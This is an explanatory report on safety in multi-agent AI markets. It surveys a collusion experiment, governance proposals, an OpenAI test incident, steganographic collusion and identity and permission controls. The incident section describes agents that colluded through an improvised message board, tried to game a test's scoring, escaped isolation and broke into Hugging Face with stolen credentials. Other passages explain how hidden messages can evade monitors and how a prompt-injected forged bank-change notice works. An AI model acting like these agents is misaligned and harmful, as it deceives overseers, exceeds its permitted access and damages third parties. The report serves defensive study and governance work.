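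The agents did not always follow the rules, and the programs took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. Nearly a quarter of the runs still reached level 3 or 4. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* had warned of this weakness of penalties.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the notices also contained the monitor's assessment of each agent's conduct and advice to diversify, whereas the constitutional notice never changed. A fourth regime, with the same personal notices but no penalties, would have separated the two effects. The monitor also penalised almost the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. Agents may therefore have learned to avoid these patterns without giving customers better prices, and the main results do not include prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge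 that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that two firms that cannot communicate are a narrow test.

Even so, the result is useful for the shipment, because a sentence in an agent's instructions is the easiest safeguard for a company to add, and here it failed against a modest incentive. The evidence that worked came from public production figures, so a rival could not get a firm fined by filing false complaints, which was possible in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

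### Whether sanctions count as emergent protection

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say compliance can emerge when each agent chooses its best response to the rules. The programs did not rewrite the agents' production plans. Except when suspended, the agents were still free to collude and pay, so in this sense their good behaviour was their own choice.

But the sanctions were an external control, because somebody other than the agents wrote the graph, ran the monitor and collected the fines, and the agents could change none of it. The firms' interaction produced the harm, and each firm improved because of what the programs would do to it, not because of anything its rival did. The experiment therefore supports the external claim more than the conditional one. It could have tested the conditional claim by letting customers' agents or a third producer respond to the published record and comparing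 the results with those of the fines alone.

In repeated trade, by contrast, the other agents impose the punishment. If the manufacturer cheats, the retailer stops buying. A ratings platform lies between these cases, because an operator keeps the record but traders decide whom to avoid. The cases differ in who detects an offence, who decides that it was one, and who punishes the offender. In the Cournot experiment, outsiders did all three. On eBay, buyers detect the offence and stop buying from the offender, while the operator decides which ratings count.

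### What a market of agents would need

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose building institutions for AI agents before the market grows. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that hire and instruct one another. These agents would trade in *sandbox economies*, controlled markets with rules designed to keep their collective behaviour safe. Market design is the first of the plan's four layers, followed by the safety of individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. The plan also includes reputation management and auditable records. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who see their own graph as a complement to the plan, it also calls for lasting cryptographic identities.

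The same group's earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), introduced the term. Baronchelli (2026) writes in *Who governs the swarm?* that the group warned that an economy of agents will otherwise emerge by accident and spill over into the human one.

The main difficulty is isolating the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues want to separate the market from the open internet and real financial systems, and to have people verify outputs before they affect the outside world. But lamps have to leave the factory and money has to reach the manufacturer, so with complete separation the companies could only simulate trade. Their proposal allows for this with "semi-permeable" sandboxes. A person might approve the final £18,000 payment but none of the forty messages that led to it, which would keep most of the speed. Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any single layer of defence to hold, but they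 expect the layers together to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. However, one persuasive text might fool both an agent and the AI system that monitors it.

A sandbox also needs an operator, and the four companies do not share one. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would rather divide the powers among several institutions, as existing markets do.

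Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that AI agents do not yet have the "social fabric" of norms, reputation and law that gives people some reason for restraint. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law fear a digital version of Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where even agents with good intentions cannot know how others will act. They want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in training each family of models.

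Agents may be constrained by the social and legal ties of the people and companies they represent. A company remains answerable for a contract that its agent makes within its authority, and Baronchelli quotes Hobbes to the effect that a representative's agreement binds the person represented. The agent doesn't need to fear a court as long as the company does. This argument holds up well for broken contracts between known companies, but it is weaker when each agent acts within its authority and the harm comes from their combined actions. Baronchelli cites experiments in which pricing algorithms, and later language models, learned to charge more than competitive prices without agreeing to do so, so customers could not sue anyone for breaking a promise.

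A much older tradition relies more on exchange itself. In 1988 Mark Miller, who later worked on object capabilities, and Eric Drexler published a set of papers on *agoric* computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. They proposed that programs should own resources such as memory and processing time, and trade them at prices they set themselves. No central planner would need to know what every program was doing. This is an example of **spontaneous order**, a pattern that arises from many separate choices without anyone designing it. Its defenders argue that secure property rights and voluntary exchange can make much of what a regulator does unnecessary. If no program can take or alter what another owns, a program can usually gain only by offering something that others want.

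But voluntary exchange is not always informed. Baronchelli describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, where Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. In simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and $38 when a weaker one did. In a later survey, people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals almost as fair as the others did. Someone who doesn't notice a bad deal will not take their business elsewhere or leave a bad rating. The two firms in the Cournot market violated nobody's property rights.

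Defenders of spontaneous order can reply that the Cournot market had only two firms and no way for others to enter. At a price of $70, a third producer with similar costs would have had good reason to undercut them. They can also address spillovers by extending property rights, so that a company whose agent passes on an infection must pay for the damage. Both replies are reasonable, but the second requires someone to trace the infection and collect the money. Miller and Drexler's markets also depend on outside help, since they must start with a computing system that makes theft impossible. Their position is therefore a version of the conditional claim in which the outside contribution is small and comes before any trade.

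## Agents that coordinate against defenders

Prices, ratings and warnings help agents by spreading information, but the same channels can spread a stolen password or a way around a safeguard. In the lamp shipment, the carrier's agent could warn the others that an invoice is false, and an attacker who controlled several agents could have them share which false invoices the bank has paid. Interaction therefore protects a network only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

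Attackers need only one method that works, and every agent that hears of it can use it immediately. A warning helps only agents that receive it in time, believe it and can act on it. But defenders may outnumber attackers, and one good warning can stop the same attack everywhere.

### Colluding and merely acting alike

**Collusion** is coordination among agents that their overseers have not authorised and that harms the agents' principals or others. It doesn't require secret messages. Firms in the Cournot market, for example, can divide the market by watching each other's output.

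Agents can also take the same harmful action without agreeing to do so. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Similar agents in the same situation often choose the same action, and here that was enough to flood the system without any agreement among them.

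Cutting off communication between agents should hinder collusion, but it could make this kind of flooding worse, because agents that can talk can agree to take turns. Researchers can tell collusion from flooding by separating the agents and checking whether the harm continues. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI misbehaved separately in similar ways before they began to collude.

### The message board at OpenAI

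OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without direct access to the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and many of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these notes were among the 198 unsolved ones.

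In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

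The agents' goal was only to pass the test. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the expected answers without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting those answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted access to that program or information about it. Because the board spread the false belief along with the useful discoveries, the agents spent days working together to overcome a check that OpenAI had not included.

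The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Most were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model made mistakes and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception.

The incident may not be typical of agents in ordinary use. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the tests left out many of the safeguards in its products. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

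*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a smaller case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. In both cases, agents colluded in tests that were supposed to keep them independent. In Anthropic's own four test incidents that summer, by contrast, the models worked alone.

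### What sharing added

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of discoveries that agents shared with each other. On 10 July, one agent found and posted working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's systems disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Within 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single worker to having administrative access to several groups of machines.

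The board also let agents run experiments that none could have run alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn from how the answer is scored. Agents with little time left therefore volunteered to risk failing their own tasks and leave what they learned for the rest, sometimes under pressure from others. One agent with plenty of time left also gave up its run after others urged it to.

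Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. They say this is hard to establish without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. By the end of the period studied, the group had still not found a general way to cheat the test.

It is less clear how much the board made the agents behave worse. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have spread skills more than bad intentions, although some agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Anderson also predicts that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than lone agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs help more. The evidence for this is mixed, since the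 agents sought each other out when they got stuck but kept to the modest goal of passing the test.

The agents also developed security for themselves. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, a coordinating agent began signing its messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and the group had sent 429 signed messages. Agents also developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing risky actions. These safeguards arose from interaction, without an operator asking for them, which gives the strong claim some support. But they protected a group that was attacking someone else, and they were imperfect: at least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

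### What stopped the agents

Restraint among the agents did little to limit the attack. One agent recognised the activity against Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset for access, and the agents dropped the idea on ethical grounds. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

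OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. Agents first built a message board in May, during training, and an internal team noticed activity on it later that month. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, which erased the board. When testing resumed on 7 July, agents still had the same impossible tasks and another place to write, and by the next day they had created a new board.

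The attack on Hugging Face faded early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. Agents then broke further into OpenAI's own systems, until an alert about unusual activity on 19 July led the company to shut down the tests.

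Sharing information eventually helped the defenders too. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were dealing with the same incident. They made this connection nine days after the break-in began. The agents had shared a new method of attack and organised hundreds of other agents around it within a day.

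### Swarms and separate agents

The OpenAI incident has no comparison group, but Anthropic has compared how cooperating and separate agents find security flaws in software, a task useful to both attackers and defenders. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Another agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned separate agents to particular parts of the same projects.

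With the model Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. However, the cooperating agents used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. Per million tokens, the cooperating agents found about ten flaws and the separate agents about three. Even this comparison is unfair to the separate agents, because about half of the cooperating agents' findings were outside the core code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods roughly equal per token.

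Cooperation did not clearly make the search more efficient, but it changed what the agents found. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. The cooperating agents built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and chose where to look. Anthropic expects such specialisation to prevail in future. Anderson adds that coordination may matter more in a real attack, where agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond and can combine weaknesses found in different places. A company could use the same methods to find and fix flaws in its own software, so the experiment does not show that cooperation favours either attackers or defenders.

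In September 2026, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported on eight simulations by Emergence AI, the company behind the simulated towns. The company tested how leading models from around the world handle cybersecurity threats and found that agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions and escape their limits. This fits what happened at OpenAI, but Emergence AI again has a commercial interest in such findings. Showing that teaming up caused the failures also requires testing the same agents when they cannot communicate.

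### When messages reveal nothing

OpenAI's staff could have read the agents' message board. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an observer reads every message and still cannot detect the collusion. They draw on research into *steganography*, which is hiding one message inside another that looks ordinary. In the strongest schemes, messages with hidden content have exactly the same probabilities as ordinary messages, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

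If harmful messages have exactly the same probability distribution as harmless ones, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will also flag 1% of harmful ones. To catch half of the harmful messages, it would have to flag half of all messages. A more intelligent monitor would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones.

This limit assumes that the colluding agents share a secret, which unrelated agents may not have. However, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite methods for establishing one covertly, including a recent method that needs no existing public-key system. The limit also assumes that the observer only reads messages. An operator that rewrote every message might destroy the hidden content, but some schemes survive changes better than others, and few companies would let an outside operator reword their contracts.

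Actual models may also fall short of the theory. In experiments that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, language models exchanged hidden messages while equally capable overseers watched. They had not been trained to do this, and larger models did better. This ability is worrying but weaker than perfect concealment. The agents at OpenAI did not need concealment, since nobody stopped them from using a board that people could read.

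Where the limit applies, it weakens mutual policing as much as outside monitoring. An honest agent that reads its partners' messages has no more evidence than an outside monitor. It cannot report a colluder it cannot identify, so reputations and sanctions become much less effective. A majority vote is also less safe, because nobody can tell how many voters are colluding.

A group of agents may also fail to act on evidence that one of them has. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, and told individual agents facts that showed which one was right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on other models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In the lamp shipment, a carrier's agent that noticed signs of collusion might therefore fail to persuade the others.

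OpenAI thinks its agents learned to use improvised channels partly because it had trained them to work together through an official one. Training agents to ignore their peers would be a crude remedy, because they would also ignore their peers' warnings. Agents can also be too attached to their own tasks. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, they sabotaged each other's work and sometimes locked each other out.

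Several proposals for governing agents would use a public-key system to let agents prove who they are. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that colluding agents could use the same keys to authenticate their hidden messages, which would make it harder for a defender to infiltrate the group.

Monitors that look beyond messages can still help. OpenAI says that its current system, which examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is consistent with the theoretical limit, which applies only to messages. But reading an agent's reasoning helps only if it reflects what the agent is actually doing, and a company can usually read the reasoning only of agents it runs itself. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest watching for the consequences of hidden coordination instead. The alerts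 at OpenAI worked this way, responding to unusual network traffic, an outage and odd account use.

### Controls that do not depend on reading messages

Some controls work even if nobody detects the collusion. Hugging Face could cut off the agents by cancelling their credentials, regardless of what they were writing to each other. OpenAI now limits which outside systems its test agents can reach, runs risky code in isolated virtual machines, and is building a way to stop every run of a given test at once. It also uses separate network controls at different levels, so agents that get past one still face another.

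Such controls can also fail. OpenAI had already blocked direct internet access, but the agents got out through flaws in a shared service they needed for their work. Isolation therefore has to cover everything the agents can reach, including services that seem unrelated to communication. Complete isolation would also prevent agents from trading or warning each other.

Where agents must interact, a cap such as the bank's £1,000 daily limit on payments to unfamiliar accounts still works, but it protects better when it applies to the whole group rather than to each agent. If each agent could send £1,000 a day, 50 colluding agents could take £50,000 a day. A single limit on the retailer's account would hold however many agents colluded and however innocent their messages looked.

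## What defenders can rely on across organisations

The retailer's bank can set a limit on the retailer's account on its own, but it cannot make the manufacturer protect its agent or the haulier keep records. Reid and colleagues, whose study the Australian government published in August 2026, treat this as the central problem. Failures can arise between agents of different organisations, and no single organisation's controls cover all the agents involved.

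Their framework therefore covers who can apply each control. An organisation that runs every agent can apply all of them. When several organisations share a framework, each controls its own agents, an agreement binds the organisations, and shared infrastructure can enforce some rules on messages. In open settings, a company's two main choices are to give its agents few powers and narrow tasks, or to join voluntary schemes and deal mainly with other members.

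### What goes wrong between companies

Reid and colleagues describe four kinds of failure in the interactions themselves. The mildest is *miscoordination*. For example, the retailer's agent and the haulier's agent may both fill in a "deadline" field, but one takes it to mean arrival and the other departure.

*Propagation* means that an error, a secret or a hostile instruction passes from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all started trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

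*Strategic failures* come from conflicting interests, as when pricing agents learn to keep prices high. *Infrastructure failures* involve the environment that agents share. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the same seller after a small price cut, the seller may raise its price, which sends them all to the next seller.

The study offers companies a choice of controls for each failure. It does not measure how well the controls work, and it leaves out cases where people break the rules they have agreed to. It is therefore a better guide to who is responsible for what than to how much protection a company would get, especially if a trading partner is dishonest.

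### The main controls

The table covers the controls that matter most when agents have no common boundary.

| Control | Who must supply it | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: a credential ties each agent to a principal | An issuer that other companies accept | The issuer checks applicants and agents keep their keys secret | A genuine agent makes a harmful request |
| Signed provenance: a record of who passed on an instruction | Every company in the chain | Nobody leaves out a step | A company signs something false |
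| Shrinking permissions: each handover grants less | The principal at the start, and whoever checks the final action | The first permission is narrow enough | An attack stays within the permission |
| Hop and rate limits | Platforms and companies that run agents | Normal traffic is predictable | An attacker works slowly or needs only one message |
| Quarantine: others stop dealing with a suspect agent | The agent's owner, its issuer and its partners | Somebody notices in time | The news arrives late, or a false alarm cuts off an honest agent |
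| Shared logs | Every company, under a common format | The records are complete | Nobody can reconstruct the missing part |
| Incident reporting | The victim, under a contract or law | Companies admit failures | Companies stay silent to protect their reputations |
| Legal liability | Contracts, courts and legislators | Investigators can trace the harm to somebody who can pay | The culprit is unknown, abroad or bankrupt |

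An issuer gives the supplier's agent an **identity** by checking that the supplier is a registered company, then signing a credential stating that the holder of a particular secret key is that company's agent. The agent signs its messages with the key, and the buyer's agent checks both signatures and the credential's expiry date. NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, because shared credentials leave gaps in accountability. Reid and colleagues would give each running copy of an agent its own identity, so that investigators can tell identical copies apart.

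Such identities would also reveal when many agents have the same owner. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. But a correctly identified agent can still be tricked into misusing its authority (the "confused deputy" problem), so companies also need to know where its request came from.

**Provenance** is a verifiable record of where a message or instruction came from and who passed it on. Suppose the retailer permits the buyer's agent to spend up to £20,000 on lamps by the end of June. The buyer's agent then permits a helper to pay £18,000 for one invoice by Friday, attaches the retailer's permission to its own, and signs both. The bank can then check every signature and confirm that each permission names the agent that signed the next one.

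The same chain can make permissions shrink. If S₀ is the set of actions that the retailer allows, and S₁ to Sₙ are the sets that later agents allow, the bank should accept only actions in

S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

which means actions that every permission in the chain allows. If the buyer's agent wrote £50,000 into the helper's permission instead of £18,000, the helper still could not spend more than the retailer's limit of £20,000.

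Ordinary business systems often can't follow such a chain. OAuth, a common standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf at another, can handle a single handover. But NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* notes that OAuth does not fully settle what happens when one agent delegates to a second, which then calls on a third. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying permissions to a person's declared intention, even when several agents and organisations are involved. For the shipment, that intention might be to pay the manufacturer for one order of lamps.

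Signatures can also show where an agent's tools came from, but not whether anyone inspected them. This matters more as agents write tools for other agents. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute work on MCP servers, which supply agents with tools. The share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

A **hop limit** caps how many times agents can forward a message. If each agent forwards it to three others, a limit of three hops lets it reach at most 39 agents (3 + 9 + 27), while a limit of ten lets it reach up to 88,572. The receiving agent has to count the signatures in the chain, because an attacker could reset a hop count written in the message. A hijacked agent could still start a new chain by presenting the harmful text as its own, so networks also need limits on how much each agent can send or spend. The worm on Microsoft's platform stopped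 only when it reached such limits. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that setting the thresholds is difficult.

**Quarantine** means cancelling a suspect agent's credentials and refusing its messages, including those about work already under way. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. Checking only at the start would also let a quarantined agent finish its current purchase. Any helpers the agent has created have to stop too.

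Without a central service, a company has no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Issuers can instead make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts 24 hours and defenders discover a hijacking at a random moment, the attacker can use it for another 12 hours on average. With ten-minute credentials, the average falls to five minutes. But each agent then needs 144 credentials a day, and it cannot trade if its issuer is down for more than ten minutes. Reid and colleagues note that frequent renewal is a poor fit for long-running agents.

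**Shared logs** can be split between companies. Each company can record and sign what its own agents did, and investigators can join the parts using the agents' identities. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, altering an old entry would change every later hash, so nobody can do it unnoticed. As Reid and colleagues point out, a signature proves only that the company stands by its record, not that the action happened. If the haulier signs a false loading time, the false time will stay in the log, though the haulier can't later deny having signed it. Sometimes there is no decisive step to find, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

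**Incident reporting** lets one company warn the others after a loss. If the manufacturer has 50 customers, a prompt report could lead all of them to hold their payments. Reid and colleagues suggest making such reports a condition of the shared agreement. Companies may otherwise stay silent to protect their reputations, and public databases mostly record failures that are already public.

**Liability** must fall on a person or company, because an agent cannot pay damages. It can also change whether protection is worth buying. In the earlier example of careless partners, protection cost 15, and neither company gained by buying it if the other did not.

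Suppose each company now has to pay for any infection it passes on. Two unprotected companies still face an expected cost of 60 each, with 20 from direct breaches and 40 in compensation to the partner. But a company that buys protection now pays only 15, because its partner covers any infection the partner passes on. If the partner is already protected, staying unprotected costs 70, so protection is worth buying whatever the partner does. This assumes the victim can always prove where an infection came from, so liability depends heavily on identities and logs.

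### A forged change of payment details

Suppose an attacker sends the manufacturer another product sheet. Its hidden text makes the supplier's agent tell the buyer's agent that the manufacturer has changed banks and that the £18,000 for the lamps should go to a new account.

The manufacturer has the first chance to stop this. It could let its agent issue invoices but require its finance manager's key to change bank details. A program outside the model would then block the notice. The manufacturer could also label outside text as tainted, as in Zha and Wang's defence against worms, so the notice would show that the new account number came from a product sheet.

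If the notice gets out, the retailer's identity check will not catch it, because it did come from the supplier's agent. The provenance check will catch it, provided the companies have agreed that such a notice needs the finance manager's signature. A program can check for that signature, so the buyer's agent doesn't have to judge whether the message sounds plausible.

Suppose the buyer's agent has no such program and accepts the notice. The payment request then reaches the bank with a permission from the retailer that names the old account. The buyer's agent cannot widen that permission, so the bank refuses the request.

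The attacker might instead persuade an employee of the retailer to approve the new account. The permission would be valid, but the bank's £1,000 daily limit on payments to unfamiliar accounts would still hold back most of the money. Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period before transactions become final, which would give the retailer time to phone the manufacturer on a number from the original contract.

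If some money leaves, the remaining controls limit the damage. The manufacturer can quarantine its agent, investigators can use the logs to trace the loss to the product sheet, and an incident report can warn other customers. The contract determines who bears the loss.

The protections lost depend on which company stays out of the arrangement. If the manufacturer stays out, the retailer cannot insist on the finance manager's signature and has to confirm every change by telephone. Investigators may never find the product sheet, and other customers may receive no warning. But the retailer's permission and the bank's checks still work.

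If the retailer stays out, the bank has no narrow permission to check the request against. The manufacturer can still block the notice, and the bank can still limit the payment. If the bank stays out, the retailer can reject the notice, but nothing outside the retailer will stop a buyer's agent that has accepted it. The haulier's absence matters little here, but it would matter a great deal if the attack were a false loading confirmation.

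The companies can therefore rely most on the controls each one applies to what it owns. The bank can refuse a payment whether or not the manufacturer has protected its agent. Tracing an attack and warning others depend much more on everyone taking part.

### How the frameworks differ

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* sorts risks by what an attack damages, using a "4C" framework with four layers. *Core* covers an agent's software, memory, tools and permissions. *Connection* covers messages, delegation and trust between agents. *Cognition* covers beliefs, goals and plans, and *Compliance* covers law, company policy and human approval.

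The forged change of bank details passes through all four layers. A poisoned document enters through the tools of the supplier's agent (Core), that agent adopts a false belief (Cognition), and the buyer's agent trusts its message (Connection). The transaction goes through because no rule requires a person to approve new accounts (Compliance). Checking each layer could help a company find gaps that a technical review alone would miss.

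One useful rule in the framework is that the system should treat it as a warning sign when several agents repeat a claim that none has checked independently. The framework also recommends separating tools that only read information from tools that can act. But the paper describes the framework as conceptual and leaves metrics and benchmarks to future work.

The research agenda by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues focuses more on undetectable attackers. Colluding agents may have valid identities, complete logs and innocent-looking messages, so most of the controls in the table would miss them. Limits on permissions and spending would still restrict what they could do. A company could use 4C to look for weak points, Reid and colleagues' study to identify who can fix each one, and the agenda to consider which attacks would still go undetected. None of these three sources tests how well its recommendations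 work together.

The frameworks also leave open what an agent should base its trust on. Reid and colleagues observe that, within one organisation, trust can rest on knowing where every agent came from. Under a shared framework, the agreement or the platform supports it. In the open, an agent has to verify a claim or do without trust. They list several mechanisms that could help, and the forged notice shows how differently these behave:

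- A reputation system would make things worse, because the manufacturer's good record lends weight to the false message.
- A *verifiable claim* is a signed statement that proves one fact without revealing others. If the manufacturer's new bank had to certify that the account belonged to the manufacturer, an honest bank could not do so for the stranger's account.
- A *commitment device*, such as a program that releases money only when agreed conditions are met, would help if the conditions included the account number.

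### Official standards by late 2026

Standards for agents were still being developed. In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the accompanying documents suggest that agents present problems that existing frameworks cannot handle.

One of those documents was a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST used it to ask for advice before starting a project. NIST (2026) wanted to know how organisations identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do, and how to stop hostile text from hijacking them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk scheduled for November on NIST's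 next steps.

In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens, which software presents to show that it may use a service. Agents can use such tokens, but the guidelines address online services in general. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post in a series on agent identity and authorisation. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December.

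*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, including shutting down unwanted activity, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. The forged change of bank details would fall outside that definition, because the attacker's hidden text directed the supplier's agent.

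Reid and colleagues point to guidance from other governments, issued by Singapore's media regulator and by the Australian Signals Directorate with its intelligence partners, but they recommend it for governing single agents. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its own guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management*.

Adoption has gone furthest where a central operator already sets the rules. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. Reid and colleagues report that it lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar services around the same time.

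Elsewhere, companies have fewer shared services to rely on. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, said that the identity systems organisations have put in place offer less fine-grained control than people and agents expect. Reid and colleagues consider the technical building blocks of identity mature, but they found no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials for open networks. They also warn that software vendors may adopt incompatible standards.

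### Whether shared services become a new perimeter

If all four companies rely on the same identity issuer and a central log, each becomes a single point of failure that the companies did not have with separate firewalls. An attacker who breaks into the issuer can pose as any of the companies, and whoever runs the log could delete the evidence.

The danger is real, but an identity service need not be able to grant access the way a perimeter does. Under zero trust, proving who you are does not give you permission to do anything. An attacker with a forged credential could send a convincing notice in the manufacturer's name, but the retailer's permission would still specify the old account. This protection works only if the bank keeps the retailer's key on file and doesn't rely solely on the identity service to verify a replacement. Otherwise the attacker could pose as the retailer and sign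 a new permission.

*Federation* divides the work among several organisations. Each company could issue identities to its own agents, and the others could agree to recognise them. Each could also keep a signed log and give the others the latest hash, so no operator could rewrite the whole history.

How much it helps to spread the work across several issuers depends on how companies combine them. Suppose each of ten issuers has an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. If a credential from any one of them is enough to act for the manufacturer, the yearly chance that an attacker can forge one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single issuer. If companies instead require matching credentials from two particular issuers, the chance that both are broken into during the year is 0.01%, but an outage at either one stops trade. If each is unavailable 1% of the time,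 independently of the other, the agents cannot trade about 2% of the time.

*Decentralised identifiers* go further by letting a company create its own identifier without a central registry. Other organisations can then sign credentials about the identifier, such as a statement that it belongs to a registered lamp manufacturer. Trusted issuers are still needed, because Douceur showed that strangers can do little without them to tell which identifiers belong to the same party.

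Reid and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt as the closest model for such an issuer. It gives websites free, automated certificates for encrypted connections, and its wide use made those connections nearly universal. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

Decentralisation also makes emergencies harder to manage. A platform operator can suspend an agent everywhere on its platform, but nobody can halt an attack that is spreading across several platforms and registries. According to Reid and colleagues, it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's trade to contain such an attack.

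The retailer, manufacturer, haulier and bank could avoid much of this problem by exchanging keys when they sign their contracts. They would then need no outside service to recognise one another, although they would still have to replace lost or stolen keys. An unknown haulier that the buyer's agent finds on the web has no such contract, so an issuer that both sides trust would have to vouch for its identity. Until such an issuer exists, the retailer can keep the first job small and hold back payment until a person has seen the lamps arrive.
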